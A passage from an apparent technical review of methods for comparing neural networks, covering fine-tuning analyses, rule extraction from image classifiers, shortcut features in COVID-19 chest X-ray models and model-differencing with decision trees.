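Similar prototypes could simply mean that fine-tuning changed the hidden weights very little. *CaffeNet fine-tuned on the Oxford 102 category flower dataset*, by the developer jimgoo, gives the settings for a related network from the same repository as the VGG-S copy. CaffeNet's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, began at 0.001 and fell tenfold every 20,000 steps. The new output layer, which started from random weights, learned ten times as fast as the layers below it. If the VGG-S copy had similar settings, its hidden layers also learned slowly.

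The training run was long, at 50,000 steps of 50 photographs each, or about 400 passes through the 6,149 training images. But by the end, the network's error on those images was almost zero (a loss of 0.00012), and when the error is that small, further steps hardly change the weights. The output layer, which learned faster than the hidden layers, may have fitted the flowers before the hidden layers had changed much. The prototypes would then look alike whether or not the original features were ideal for flowers, and the eyes and beaks could be leftovers whose removal would hardly have reduced the error.

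Comparing prototypes of randomly chosen groups of neurons would help separate these explanations. If those prototypes also looked nearly the same in both networks, the similarity would reflect a general lack of change and provide little information about flowers.

The rerouting claim would have failed if the neurons in a sunflower rule had produced prototypes of petals in the fine-tuned network but of dogs or cars in the original. Counting activations would test the claim more exactly. Suppose three neurons form the tail of the sunflower rule, and all three are on in 90% of the sunflower photographs in the fine-tuned network. If all three are on in 85% of those photographs in the original network, and rarely on together for other flowers, the group existed before fine-tuning. If the original figure is 10%, fine-tuning assembled the group, even if the prototypes look alike.

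Another test is to fix all the hidden weights and train only the new output layer. If this network recognised flowers as well as the fully fine-tuned one, the old features would be enough. If it did much worse, the hidden layers must have learned something useful during fine-tuning. The test would have been easy to run, since jimgoo's settings file includes a comment on how to switch off learning in any layer.

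There is a little evidence that the inherited features mattered. The fine-tuned CaffeNet classified about 93% of 1,020 held-out photographs correctly, while one user, commenting below the published settings, reported training the network from scratch and failing to reach 80% after 100,000 steps. This is an anecdote about the sibling network, and it shows that ImageNet training helped but doesn't show that the features stayed the same.

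### Learned features before and after fine-tuning

More recent studies examine whether fine-tuning reuses existing features or creates new ones, and many analyze learned features instead of single neurons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. A feature can involve many neurons and share each of them with many other features.

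In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on ImageNet photographs and used it to compare CLIP before and after adaptation to new classification tasks. The features active for an image changed only slightly. Most of the improvement came from new links between existing features and the classes of the new task, similar to what Fischer and colleagues proposed for VGG-S.

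However, this adaptation method froze all of CLIP's weights and trained only a few extra inputs, called prompts, that the model processes along with the image and the text. The prompts could still have changed which features were active, so the result was not guaranteed, but the model had little opportunity to learn new detectors.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured rerouting in language models in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They fine-tuned three models, with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights, on five kinds of mathematical problem that the models initially handled badly. At each stage they looked for the circuit, the components (nodes) and connections (edges) that mattered most to the answers. They scored each edge by estimating how much the output would change if the edge carried the signal from an altered problem, such as a subtraction instead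 of an addition, and kept the top 5%.

They then calculated a rate of change over n stages of training:

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (number of items that changed between stages t and t + 1) / (number of items in the first circuit)

In the three highlighted tasks, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. The components in use stayed largely the same while the connections between them changed, as the rerouting account predicts.

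Some of this gap may come from how the circuits are defined. A node with ten edges in the circuit can lose nine of them and still count as unchanged. A node is also a large component, such as an attention head, which combines information from different words, and it could learn to compute something new while staying in the circuit. The study is therefore stronger evidence for extensive rewiring than for unchanged features.

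*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) both summarise earlier research as showing that fine-tuning mainly adjusts what a model can already do. They add that the weights stay close to their original values and that most of the change is in the later layers. But Wang and colleagues point out that many such studies used general training data or tasks the original model was already good at. ImageNet and flower photographs are also fairly similar, so reuse on flowers gives little reason to expect reuse on, say, chest X-rays.

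New features are hard to count directly. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the activations of both models. Researchers usually call a feature exclusive to one model if it contributes strongly to that model's activations and weakly to the other's, but *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that many features flagged this way are concepts that both models share.

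The size of the dictionary can also affect the comparison. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which the shared and exclusive factors were known in advance. Shared and exclusive features appeared to differ in how often they were active when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 factors, but the difference disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450 factors. A feature that seems new may therefore result from the dictionary's size, just as a rule may depend on the rule miner's settings.

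*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that also separates the effect of new training from the effect of new probe images. The method starts with a dictionary trained on the original model and trains it further under different conditions: the original model with the new data, the fine-tuned model with the old data, and finally the fine-tuned model with the new data. Only features exclusive to the last condition are likely to come from fine-tuning. A similar design would suit VGG-S, because a flower rule that also appears when the original network processes the flower photographs cannot come from fine-tuning. The original network has no outputs for most of these flowers, so the rule's head would have to use the photographs' true labels.

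### Matching rules between two networks

Redescription mining could replace the comparison by eye with a number, and it does not require neurons to keep the same positions. A redescription is a pair of rules about different sets of measurements that pick out nearly the same inputs. One rule might involve neurons in the original network, while the other might involve neurons in the fine-tuned copy. *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models* (Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber, 2025) presents a version for neural networks.

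Their method runs the same inputs through both networks and divides the activations of one neuron in the first network into intervals. It then trains a decision tree to predict each input's interval from the second network's neurons. Each path through the tree gives a rule, which the method pairs with the interval it best matches. The method also searches for groups of neurons. The rules can use "and", "or" and "not", and because they use intervals, they keep some of the information about activation strength that ExplaiNN's on/off table discards.

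The Jaccard index measures how well two rules match. If S₁ is the set of inputs that satisfy the first rule and S₂ the set that satisfy the second, then

J = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

This is the number of inputs that satisfy both rules divided by the number that satisfy at least one. It is 1 if the rules cover exactly the same inputs and 0 if no input satisfies both.

The paper's opening example uses a network that predicts levels of dementia. It pairs a rule about three of the network's neurons with a rule about five clinical measurements. Twelve patients satisfy both rules and 16 satisfy at least one, so J = 12/16 = 0.75. Of those 16 patients, one had Alzheimer's disease, seven had late cognitive impairment and eight had early cognitive impairment. None was cognitively healthy, so the three neurons seem to help detect impairment.

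The method also calculates how likely such an overlap would be if the two rules were unrelated. Let n be the number of inputs, s the number that satisfy both rules, and p₁ and p₂ the shares that satisfy each rule. For unrelated rules, an input satisfies both with probability q = p₁p₂, and the p-value is the probability of s or more such inputs:

p = Σₖ₌ₛⁿ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose, for example, there are 275 patients and each rule covers 14 of them. Then q = (14/275)² ≈ 0.0026, and the expected overlap is 0.7 patients. The probability of an overlap of 12 or more is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The paper reports a p-value of 7.85 × 10⁻¹³ for its actual example.

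Mihelčić and colleagues used the method to relate the last hidden layers of several networks. In the table, a neuron counts as matched if it forms one side of a redescription on its own.

| Networks | Inputs | Neurons matched | Average Jaccard index | Redescriptions with an index of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks of different depths, trained on MNIST digits | 5,000 | 681 of 768 | 0.48 | 12,332 |
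| Four ResNet networks with different random starts, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs | 5,000 | 1,438 of 2,048 | 0.39 | 1,901 |
| BERT and the smaller BertMini, fine-tuned on news articles | 7,600 | 1,020 of 1,024 | 0.78 | More than 20,000 |

These experiments accepted any redescription with an index of at least 0.3, so many of the matches are loose, but the best are very close. In the first digit network, a rule requiring one neuron's activation to be above 0.4 picked out almost the same images as a five-neuron rule in the second network and a longer rule in the third. The index was 0.97 on the images used for mining and 0.95 on the networks' training images, which were not used for mining. Of the 6,384 training images that satisfied all three rules, 6,382 showed the digit 1. Networks can evidently divide the same task among their neurons in different ways.

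The researchers also checked whether the method finds matches where there should be few. On each of three datasets, they compared ten pairs of trained networks with the same ten pairs before training. With a minimum index of 0.8, they matched significantly more neurons in the trained pairs (p < 0.0001 on every dataset). The number of matched neurons also tended to rise with two standard measures of network similarity, although for one measure the relationship was not significant on CIFAR-10.

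### What a small p-value leaves open

A small p-value shows that two rules pick out the same inputs more often than unrelated rules would, but the Jaccard index is also needed to show how closely they match. If two rules each cover 1,000 of 5,000 images, chance alone would give an overlap of about 200. An overlap of 235 has a p-value below 0.01, but a Jaccard index of only 235/1,765, or 0.13.

The p-values also overstate the evidence, because the formula is for two rules chosen in advance, while the miner tries a great many rules and keeps the best matches. It is more informative to check the surviving pairs on other inputs, as Mihelčić and colleagues did. The digit rule passed this check easily, but the index of a redescription linking BERT neurons to words in business articles, including "wednesday" and "target", fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

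Even a close match that holds on new inputs doesn't show what caused it. Two accurate digit networks will both have neurons that distinguish 1s from other digits because both learned the same task, and this would probably be true even if they were trained on different collections of digits. A missing match might be due to different training data, a different random start or an incomplete search.

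The experiments could not separate these causes because the networks in each comparison were trained on the same task and dataset. Mihelčić and colleagues suggest using the method to study transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is adapted to another, but they report no comparison of a network before and after fine-tuning.

A high index for VGG-S on new flower photographs would show that the original network already had neurons that picked out the same flowers. A low index would show that the fine-tuned network had developed a distinction the miner could not find in the original. To attribute that distinction to the flower photographs rather than to the extra training, one would also need a copy of VGG-S trained for just as long on more ImageNet photographs.

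## Networks trained separately on related datasets

Kernel 12 in one network has no particular relation to kernel 12 in another that started from different random weights, because the numbers only give the order in which the kernels are stored. Swapping kernels 12 and 40 within a network, along with all their connections, would change the names in its rules but not its outputs. Comparing the rules of separately trained networks therefore requires a vocabulary that applies to both.

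Redescription mining matches rules that pick out the same inputs, so it does not need names for the kernels. The alternative is to name each kernel after something a person can recognise, such as an object or a body part, and then compare the rules using those names. But naming the kernels relies on images, so this method also depends on the probe dataset.

### When a kernel counts as true

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, introduced the method that Ngan and colleagues later used on faces. For image i and kernel k, ERIC adds up the sizes of all the activations in the kernel's output grid, ignoring minus signs, to get a total response aᵢₖ. The threshold for counting the kernel as true is the average of this total over the n training images:

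θₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢₖ

The rules come from a decision tree that ERIC fits to predict the network's output, right or wrong, from the kernels' true-or-false values.

"True" therefore means "more active than usual for these training images", and the usual level depends on the mix of classes. Suppose a kernel's total response averages 10 on huskies and 2 on other animals. If half the training images show huskies, the threshold is 6. If a tenth of them do, it is 2.8. The same kernel, responding to the same photograph with a value of 4, would be false in the first case and true in the second. Recomputing both networks' thresholds on one common set of images would remove this difference.

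Townsend and colleagues tried ERIC on photographs of five kinds of road scene: desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. They trained a new network for each of the ten possible sets of three classes, so the networks' datasets overlapped. They printed example rules for only one set and did not compare rules between networks.

They named the kernels by hand, after looking at the ten images that activated each one most strongly. Some names were easy to choose, such as "crowd" and "tree tops". One kernel became "grey" because some of its images had large grey areas, and another got the makeshift name "TreesMisc". With these names, one rule for telling apart desert roads, forest roads and streets reads:

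Crowd ∧ ¬Grass → street

Townsend and colleagues point out that an image with people and no grass does not always show a street. The rule that labels such images as streets works because crowds are rare on desert and forest roads. A network that also had to recognise stadiums could not rely on it. A rule describes how a network chooses among the classes in its label set, so replacing one class can change the rules for the others, even if their photographs stay the same.

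The rules also described some networks much better than others. The rules' accuracy on validation images was only 0.1 percentage points below the network's for desert roads, forest roads and highways, but 20.8 points below for driveways, forest roads and streets. If only one of two networks has such a large gap, their rule sets may differ because of the extraction rather than the networks.

### Naming kernels automatically

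*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) names kernels with an algorithm instead of by hand. It also turns kernel responses into true-or-false values, but its threshold is 0.6 times the kernel's average response plus 0.7 times the standard deviation, so it still depends on the training images. Instead of a decision tree, it uses a rule learner that produces general rules with exceptions, such as "the image is a bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed, unless exception 1 applies".

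To name a kernel, the algorithm needs images in which people have labelled every pixel with the object it belongs to. Padalkar and colleagues used ADE20k, one of the two collections in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The algorithm takes the ten images with the strongest response, enlarges the kernel's output grid to the size of each image, and keeps only the area where the kernel responded. For each concept it then calculates

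score = (pixels of the concept inside that area) / (all pixels in that area)

It adds up the scores over the ten images, rescales them, and names the kernel after the highest-scoring concept, plus any others within a chosen margin. If a kernel scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and the margin is 0.1, its name is "cabinets1 door1". The numbers distinguish kernels that share a name. A wider margin makes at least one of the concepts more likely to fit a given image, but makes the names less specific.

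In the 2023 workshop version of *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta published rule sets with named predicates for two networks. One network classified bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, and the other classified desert roads, driveways and forest roads. Some of the rules are easy to follow, such as that an image shows a bedroom if it contains a bed, or a forest road if it contains trees and no houses or buildings.

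Other rules show how coarse the kernel names are. Eight kernels in the first network are named "cabinet", and the main kitchen rule requires "cabinet1" together with either "cabinet4" or "cabinet8". A kernel named "cabinet" in another network would not necessarily respond to the same images as any of these eight. In the second network, the last rule assigns an image to forest road when a kernel named "road2" is off and no earlier rule applies.

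The kernels' names carry some information. Padalkar and colleagues trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then wrote their own rule that an image is a beach if the sand and water kernels are both true. The rule recognised 690 of 1,000 beach photographs, although the network had not been trained to recognise beaches. However, they did not report how many photographs of lakes or deserts also satisfied the rule, so the test does not show how specific the two kernels are.

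### Pleural effusion and COVID-19

Ngan and colleagues used ERIC to compare networks trained for two related medical tasks. For the first, they took 400 frontal chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, half of them healthy and half showing pleural effusion. They used another 80 for validation. For the second, they combined healthy X-rays from CheXpert with 200 COVID-19 images from a different collection, and kept 40 more COVID-19 images for validation.

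Each task had five networks, trained with different random seeds and different splits of the images. All ten networks used the VGG16 architecture and the same training method, which encourages each class to rely on a few strongly active kernels. The healthy images for both tasks came from the same source. These shared features remove several possible causes of a difference between the two groups, and training five networks per task makes it less likely that a difference comes from one unusual network.

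Most medical images lack object labels like those in ADE20k, so Ngan and colleagues described kernels by position instead. For each kernel in the last convolutional layer, they took the ten training images that produced the strongest response and combined the kernel's output grids into one heat map, which they called a fingerprint. This works only because the X-rays are all frontal, so each part of the body appears in roughly the same place.

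They shrank the fingerprints to 12 by 12 squares, reduced each to three numbers, and used a standard clustering method to group similar ones. Four groups corresponded to parts of the chest:

- the mediastinum, which is the middle of the chest and includes the heart
- the cardiophrenic region, where the heart meets the diaphragm
- the central and peripheral lung
- the diaphragm and the area below it

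A fifth group, called "redundant", held fingerprints with no clear region, such as those that highlighted the image border. It contained 66% of the effusion networks' fingerprints. The researchers formed the groups using only the effusion networks, then assigned the COVID-19 networks' fingerprints to the same groups.

| | Effusion networks | COVID-19 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the networks | 95.4% | 98.6% |
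| Average accuracy of the rules | 93.6% | 98.6% |
| Average fidelity of the rules | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Most common regions | Central and peripheral lung, then mediastinum | Central and peripheral lung and cardiophrenic region, about equally |

In the COVID-19 networks, the mediastinum's share of the fingerprints fell and the cardiophrenic region's share rose. Ngan and colleagues suggest that more of the COVID-19 patients had a lot of fluid low in the lungs, which would make the cardiophrenic region look cloudy.

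This shift is in the kernels, not the rules. The count includes kernels that appear in no rule and leaves out the redundant group, about two thirds of the total in the effusion networks. Since the groups come from the effusion networks, a region that mattered only for COVID-19 would have had no group of its own, and its fingerprints would have gone to the nearest existing group or the redundant one.

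The fingerprints also depend on the probe dataset, which for each network is its own training images, and half of those images differ between the two tasks. If the COVID-19 images were framed slightly differently, the same part of the body would fall on different squares of the grid. The researchers could have checked this by making all the fingerprints from one common set of X-rays.

The rules are short, with at most three literals each. For each task, Ngan and colleagues published several rules from one network. They interpreted each kernel by comparing the images that produced its strongest and weakest responses.

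| Task | Rule | What the literals appear to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | DH ∧ ¬IB ∧ ¬N → healthy | Clear lung edges, a normal-sized heart and no fluid near it |
| Effusion | DH ∧ IB → effusion | Clear lung edges, but haziness near the heart |
| Effusion | ¬DH → effusion | Hazy lung edges |
| COVID-19 | MC → healthy | A sharp image with strong contrast |
| COVID-19 | ¬MC ∧ NY ∧ ¬ET → COVID-19 | A grey image, with haziness around the lower spine and at the lung edges |
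| COVID-19 | ¬MC ∧ ¬NY ∧ E → COVID-19 | A grey image, with a clear lower spine but a cloudy cardiophrenic region |
| COVID-19 | ¬MC ∧ ¬NY ∧ ¬E → healthy | A grey image, with both areas clear |

The effusion rules resemble what a doctor might look for, but the COVID-19 rules begin with kernel MC, which responds to the contrast of the whole image. If the contrast is strong, the rules classify the patient as healthy whatever the lungs look like. Both published rules for COVID-19 require a grey image.

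### Disease or image source?

Ngan and colleagues identified MC as a spurious feature that should prompt a correction, since greyness is not a symptom. They had noted beforehand that combining two collections risked introducing such features. In the effusion task, both classes came from CheXpert, so recognising the collection could not help a network. In the COVID-19 task, every COVID-19 image came from one collection and every healthy image from the other, so a network could get every answer right by recognising the collection, without using any sign of disease. High fidelity does not rule this out, because rules about the collection can imitate such a network perfectly.

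The collections are easy to tell apart. Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020), in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, assembled the COVID-19 images from websites and publications. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square to hide most of the lungs, then trained a network to identify which of four collections the X-ray came from.

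Maguolo and Nanni used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a random image from one collection above a random image from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The area was 0.987 for CheXpert against the COVID-19 collection. They remarked that CheXpert's images seemed to have unusually strong contrast, the same property that MC appears to detect.

Ngan and colleagues applied a standard contrast correction to all their images, but this probably did not solve the problem. When Maguolo and Nanni applied the same correction, along with cropping and a smaller black square, the result was still 0.957. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported near-perfect recognition of which of four large collections, including CheXpert, an image came from.

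A similar cue turned up in another COVID-19 dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each test for one kind of shortcut, such as contrast. If a detector can separate a dataset's COVID-19 images from the others, the shortcut is available to any network trained on that dataset. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

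The source of the images might also explain the shift towards the cardiophrenic region. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on the collection of Cohen and colleagues and COVID-negative images from a US hospital. They called this arrangement near worst-case confounding. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

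DeGrave and colleagues also made heat maps of the areas that mattered most to the predictions, which often highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19, and DeGrave and colleagues think they reflect how the patient was positioned and whether the beam entered from the front or the back. The heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front, which is how hospitals often X-ray patients who are too ill to stand. The outline of the heart meets the diaphragm in the cardiophrenic region, so a network that used these cues could develop many kernels there. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because the healthy images came from a different collection than those in the study by Ngan and colleagues.

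But the networks probably also learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to alter X-rays so that COVID-negative images resembled COVID-positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, as well as the text markers and image borders. The haziness around the lower spine and at the lung edges in Ngan and colleagues' rules could also be a real sign.

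The COVID-19 rules appear to mix disease and image source. MC almost certainly reflects the source, the haziness literals plausibly reflect the disease, and the shift towards the cardiophrenic region could reflect either. MC belongs to the redundant group, so the comparison of regions leaves out the clearest evidence of this mixing. The COVID-19 networks lost almost no accuracy when the researchers muted that whole group, but the remaining kernels could contain other information about the source.

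Researchers could help separate the two explanations by training a third, control group of networks to distinguish healthy CheXpert images from healthy images collected from websites and publications. If these networks also had many cardiophrenic kernels, the image source would be enough to explain the shift.

Taking both classes from similar hospitals would help too, but might not be enough. DeGrave and colleagues tried this with images from a single region of Spain, and those networks also did much worse on images from elsewhere.

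### One neuron, two names

Using labelled objects avoids some of the problems of labelled positions, but the names then depend on the labelled images. Ramaswamy and colleagues give many examples from one scene-recognition network, whose neurons they named with both ADE20k and Pascal. The score below measures how well the area where a neuron responds overlaps with the named object, and they accepted a name if its score was above 0.04.

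| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal | Score with ADE20k | Score with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | Potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 257 | Tent | Bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | Washer | Bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 446 | Pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |

The names for neuron 9 differ only in wording, while the other pairs are unrelated. "Tent" and "washer" barely reached the minimum score, so they may be the best of several poor matches. ADE20k also has a label for buses, so a missing label does not explain the result for neuron 257.

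One possible explanation is that the neurons respond to both objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this in their appendix, which counts 69 neurons with very different names (the main text counts 60), and found that only seven responded strongly to both of the objects in their names. The photographs also differ between the collections. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

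Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training dataset. To measure the resemblance for ADE20k and Pascal, they retrained only the network's final layer on each one to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of the images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k was somewhat closer to the training data, though neither was a close match.

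This advice is sensible for one network, but following it in a comparison would mean using a different probe dataset for each network, and that alone could produce different names. A kernel named "tent" in one network's rule and a kernel named "bus" in the other's might have the same function. It is safer to name the kernels of both networks with both probe datasets and rely only on differences that appear with each dataset.

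### Counting the rules

Comparing the number of rules does not involve names. In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from networks trained on three datasets: the MNIST handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and the FER2013 photographs of faces, which they sorted into happy and not happy.

The rules combine individual pixels with small patches of the image. A first network estimates, for each patch, how likely it is to belong to each class. A second network uses these estimates together with the whole image to make the final prediction. A rule might then require a patch near the top to look like part of a 9 and another patch not to look like part of a 4.

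| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FER2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 28,709 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Average conditions per rule | 3.18 | 3.98 | 3.75 |
| Average training images covered by a rule | 473 | 6.2 | 23.4 |
| Fidelity on test images | 99.05% | 76.55% | 91.49% |

The CIFAR-10 network has 12 times as many rules as the MNIST network, but its decision process isn't necessarily more complicated. The extraction method first creates a rule for every training image, and each rule must match the network's output on all the training images it covers. The method then keeps the rules that cover the most images until every training image is covered. If the images vary a lot, each rule covers only a few, so the method needs more rules.

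Position matters especially because each condition refers to a fixed place in the image. Digits are usually centred, and one rule for the digit 0 covers 3,362 training images. A truck can appear almost anywhere and at any size, and one of the published truck rules covers only seven images. A network might use a single detector to find wheels anywhere in the image, but the rules would still need separate conditions for a wheel on the left and one on the right.

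The CIFAR-10 rules also match their network less often than the reported 76.55%. No rule applied to 24.42% of the test images, and Boutay and colleagues counted these as agreement with the network. When at least one rule applied, the rules matched the network about 69% of the time, since (76.55 − 24.42) / (100 − 24.42) = 0.69. Many of the 22,233 rules may therefore describe particular training images rather than a general way of classifying images.

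The three experiments differ in other ways. FER2013 has two classes while the other datasets have ten, and the FER2013 network had a different structure and used larger patches. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the computation required, so the results do not show how much the number of rules would vary between training runs.

Padalkar and colleagues provide a better test of how informative rule-set size is, because they applied several methods to the same datasets. They measured size as the total number of conditions in all the rules. The figures for ERIC, however, come from earlier papers, which used their own networks.

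| Classes in the training dataset | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 52 | 28 | 12 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 118 | 49 | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 127 | 26 | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 176 | 60 | 23 |
| Five kinds of room | 171 | 131 | 30 |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | 626 | 418 | 99 |

Ngan and colleagues used sparse training for their X-ray networks. For the same three classes (desert road, forest road and street), the size of the extracted rule set ranges from 7 to 127 depending on the method. Replacing forest road and street with driveway and highway raises the size of NeSyFOLD's rule set only from 26 to 60. Changing the method can therefore affect the size much more than changing the data.

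Within one column, rule sets generally have more conditions when the data has more classes or classes that are harder to tell apart. For three sets of three classes each, NeSyFOLD needed 26 conditions where the network was 96% accurate, 49 where it was 94% accurate and 60 where it was 89% accurate. A larger rule set may thus mean only that the task was harder. Sawant and Krejčí treat size mainly as a measure of how easily a person can understand the rules, which is a safer use.

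A fair comparison of sizes would need the same extraction method and settings, the same number of classes and training images, and rules with similar fidelity. Even then, a small difference could be due to chance. In five runs on the same traffic signs, NeSyFOLD's rules averaged 418 ± 79 conditions in total.

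## Rules built from predictions alone, and how closely they fit

A researcher can also compare two networks from their predictions alone, by giving both the same inputs and describing where their answers differ. The description uses features of the inputs, such as a patient's age, so the researcher doesn't have to name any kernels.

Counting how often two models' answers differ is easy, and it can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) note in *What Changed?* that a retrained model can answer differently from its predecessor on some groups of inputs while its overall accuracy stays the same. Rules help identify those groups.

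### Fitting a tree to the disagreements

Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, present DeltaXplainer, a method for comparing two models that each choose between the same two classes. It works on tables of numbers and has four steps:

1. Pool the training data of both models.
2. Run every pooled example through both models, and mark it 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they agree.
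3. Fit a decision tree that predicts this mark from the example's features.
4. Keep the branches that end in 1 and turn each into a rule, merging repeated tests of the same feature into a range.

The user controls one setting, the minimum number of examples in each leaf of the tree. A higher minimum gives fewer, broader rules.

Rida and colleagues tested the method on artificial loan applications and on real data about electricity prices and forest cover. They took 10,000 examples from each source, split them into an earlier and a later part, and altered the later part. They trained the first model on the earlier part and the second on both parts. Both models were random forests, not neural networks. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

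The alterations were random noise, shuffled feature values, or a large constant added to several features. In one loan example, the constant raised the applicants' age, salary and education level. DeltaXplainer returned four rules, all for salaries above 170,824.88, one of which also required an age above 129.62. No real applicant is that old, so this rule correctly points to the altered data.

The results for electricity prices show which differences the method missed. Precision is how often the models actually differ on the inputs that the rules cover. Recall is the share of all differences between the models that the rules cover. The figures are averages over ten runs.

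| Alteration | Smallest leaf allowed | Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 example | 61.5 | 39% | 39% |
| Noise | 1% of examples | 2.0 | 52% | 25% |
| Shuffled values | 1 example | 549.6 | 55% | 51% |
| Shuffled values | 1% of examples | 30.3 | 57% | 51% |
| Added constant | 1 example | 45.0 | 86% | 84% |
| Added constant | 1% of examples | 7.5 | 86% | 82% |

The added constant produced clustered disagreements, and a handful of rules covered most of them. The noise produced small, scattered disagreements, and the rules missed most of those. Even so, the two rules in the second row correctly predicted agreement or disagreement for 95% of the inputs. The published figures imply that the models disagreed on only about 5% of inputs, so using no rules and predicting agreement for every input would have been about as accurate.

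Rida and colleagues also describe the changes from shuffling as small, but their figures imply that the models disagreed on roughly 45% of the inputs, so a precision of 57% is only somewhat better than picking inputs at random.

On the noisy loan data, the method returned no rules when each leaf had to contain at least 1% of the examples. The models still differed on some inputs, so an empty rule set does not show that two models agree. The second model also always had more training examples than the first, and every experiment altered the added examples, so the rules do not separate the effect of the alteration from the effect of extra data.

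### One tree for each model

The alternative is to fit a separate surrogate tree to each model and compare the two trees. Comparing them by eye is unreliable, because trees that look different can compute the same function. Suppose three trees classify photographs as husky or wolf. Tree A tests for snow first and, if there is snow, for grey fur. Tree B tests for grey fur first and, if the fur is grey, for snow. Tree C tests only for grey fur.

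| Grey fur | Snow | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wolf | Wolf | Wolf |
| Yes | No | Husky | Husky | Wolf |
| No | Yes | Husky | Husky | Husky |
| No | No | Husky | Husky | Husky |

A and B start with different questions but always give the same answer.

*An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (Xiao, Nguena Timo and colleagues, 2020) describes an exact way to compare trees whose features are all yes-or-no. The method builds a third tree, the distinguishing tree, by following both trees at once and keeping track of the feature values so far. For a photograph without snow, A predicts "husky" immediately, while C still tests the fur. If the fur is grey, C predicts "wolf", so the method records a disagreement for grey animals without snow. If there is snow, both trees test the fur and then agree.

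Xiao and colleagues state that an input lies on a recorded path exactly when the two trees give different answers for it. If there are no recorded paths, the trees are equivalent, even if they look different.

They also define a degree of equivalence, the share of overlapping pairs of rules that give the same class. In their worked example, eight pairs overlap and five agree, so the degree is 5/8. This degree can differ from the share of inputs on which the trees agree. For example, trees A and C agree on three of four overlapping pairs, but they agree on 99% of the photographs if only 1% show a grey animal without snow.

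The guarantee covers only the two trees, not the models they imitate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that Vidal and Schiffer found a way to avoid approximation for random forests by compiling any forest into a single tree that computes the same function. But they also proved that checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

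Comparing two separate trees also produces many rules. A tree up to six questions deep can have 64 leaves, so two such trees have up to 4,096 pairs of leaves to check. Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, reduce the number by growing both trees together as a joint surrogate tree. At each step, they choose the question that best separates the predictions of both models taken together. The two trees diverge only when one model's predictions can be separated perfectly with one more question, or no longer need separating.

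For one pair of models that predict diabetes, the separate trees first split on whether plasma glucose was below a threshold, which was 133.5 for one model and 129.5 for the other. Haldar and colleagues point out that the joint tree used the same first split, at 127.5, for both models. It needed only nine rules to describe where the models differed.

Over 26 pairs of models, separate trees gave an average of 337 difference rules, while joint trees gave 21. Precision hardly changed, but recall was about 23% lower with the joint trees, so their shorter rule sets missed more of the real differences.

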